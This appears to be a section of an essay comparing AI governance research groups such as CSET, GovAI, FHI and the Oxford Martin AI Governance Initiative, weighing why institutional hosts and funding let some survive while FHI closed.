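The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, writes mainly for government. It opened in January 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, about three times the maximum value of the same donor's 2018 grant to FHI. CSET grew to several dozen staff, including data scientists and translators of Chinese documents. Much of its output has been short briefs on subjects such as chips, talent and military AI, and its researchers also testify to Congress.

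CSET had several advantages that FHI lacked. It belongs to Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, which trains diplomats and other officials and so has reason to value advice to government. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run a research agency for the American intelligence services. He could recruit people with government experience and knew what their former colleagues would read. Georgetown also knew from the start that CSET was meant to be large, whereas Oxford's philosophers had agreed to house a handful of people at FHI for three years and ended up with 40.

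Carrick Flynn, the Yale-trained lawyer who had done office work at FHI, later moved to CSET at Georgetown. In 2020 he co-wrote a paper there urging the United States and its allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment so that China would keep depending on them for advanced chips. His interests had not changed, but his new host regarded his policy work as part of its business.

The American export controls of October 2022 covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. Many people had argued for such controls, and Matheny had joined the White House in 2021, so it is hard to say how much CSET's research contributed. But CSET found an audience for research on AI and chips well before ChatGPT, because officials were already worried about China.

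Not every university could do the same. Washington has many people who move between government, think tanks and teaching, and Georgetown is close to the officials CSET wants to reach. A British university has fewer such people to hire. CSET also started with five years of funding, so it did not have to prove itself to academic funders first.

### AI governance elsewhere in Oxford

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is a closer comparison, because it is at the university GovAI left. Robert Trager, who was in GovAI's core team when it relaunched, co-directs it. He also has a post at Oxford's school of government and has continued to work with GovAI. Much of the initiative's research is about international agreements on AI, including how one country could check that another was keeping its promises. Ord now also works on AI governance at the Martin School.

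The Martin School is in the university's social sciences division, while the Faculty of Philosophy is in humanities. The school had encouraged policy work long before it had an AI governance programme. Sandberg recalls that under Ian Goldin, an early director, researchers had to be able to answer "so what?", and that the school would help them take useful findings to governments anywhere in the world. It provided about 60% of FHI's funding between 2005 and 2016, including money for a programme on future technology that produced a famous estimate that automation might threaten 47% of jobs. The research on employment later continued in other Martin School programmes, so at least one of FHI's projects stayed at Oxford.

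FHI closed even though it had a sympathetic backer within the university, the Martin School, for most of its life. The Martin School could give money and encouragement, but the Faculty of Philosophy employed FHI's staff and ran its accounts. A group's formal employer seems to matter more to its survival than its supporters elsewhere in the university.

Because of the initiative, a move by GovAI to another part of Oxford in 2021 looks more feasible now than it would have at the time. But the initiative began after GovAI had left, when AI governance was better known and a university had more to gain from it. A transfer would also have needed the consent of several departments, and FHI's attempt to arrange one failed. A move might not have solved Dafoe's problem either. Oxford evidently allows Trager to work with a non-profit, but that is much easier to approve than a senior job at an AI company.

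### Weighing the explanations

Being employed by a university doesn't in itself prevent policy work, since CSET does it as a university centre and Trager does it at Oxford. Universities do make some things slower, though, and GovAI's leaders said they gained flexibility by leaving. University employment may be a bigger obstacle to training. GovAI now takes dozens of fellows a year for three months each, and a university would need a great deal of paperwork if it treated every one of them as an appointment.

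FHI's place in a philosophy faculty is a better explanation. Groups in a school of foreign service and an interdisciplinary policy school had hosts that valued advice to governments, while the philosophers valued journal articles. This explains why FHI's policy work earned it so little credit with the faculty, but not why the faculty stopped FHI from hiring. FHI also employed respected philosophers, and the faculty was willing to work with economists at GPI.

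The contrast with the faculty's other institutes suggests that its poor relations with FHI had causes particular to FHI. Several former staff told Ough that relations grew worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. But GPI opened that year and survived under the same faculty, so the chair is unlikely to have opposed all research of this kind. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that one former member of FHI wondered whether academics had resented its success, though this is speculation. FHI's size, its carelessness about rules and Bostrom's neglect of the faculty are better documented, and GPI had no comparable reputation for being difficult. GovAI suffered from this quarrel because it was part of FHI, until it left.

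Every group in the table that was still open when ChatGPT came out could benefit from governments' new interest in AI. FHI was well known and had worked on the subject for a decade, but it closed less than a year and a half later. The new demand was of little use to FHI because it could not hire people to meet it. For groups that could hire, demand probably explains much of their growth after 2023, whether or not they were in a university.

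The comparison covers only a handful of groups, and Open Philanthropy funded several of them. It also leaves out any team that left a university and then quietly failed, which would make leaving look safer than it was. Given those limits, GovAI most likely needed to get away from FHI's particular host more than from universities in general. A school of government willing to host it might have suited its research nearly as well, though perhaps not its fellowships.

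No similar team stayed at Rethink Priorities under the old name, so IAPS has no equivalent of FHI. CSET is the more useful comparison. It is legally part of Georgetown, which employs its staff and holds its money, but officials know it by its own name and for its work on a single subject. IAPS has had much the same arrangement with Rethink Priorities since 2023. The main difference is that Georgetown's name also helps CSET gain access in Washington, while IAPS has had to rely on partners such as CNAS for that kind of standing or build its own.
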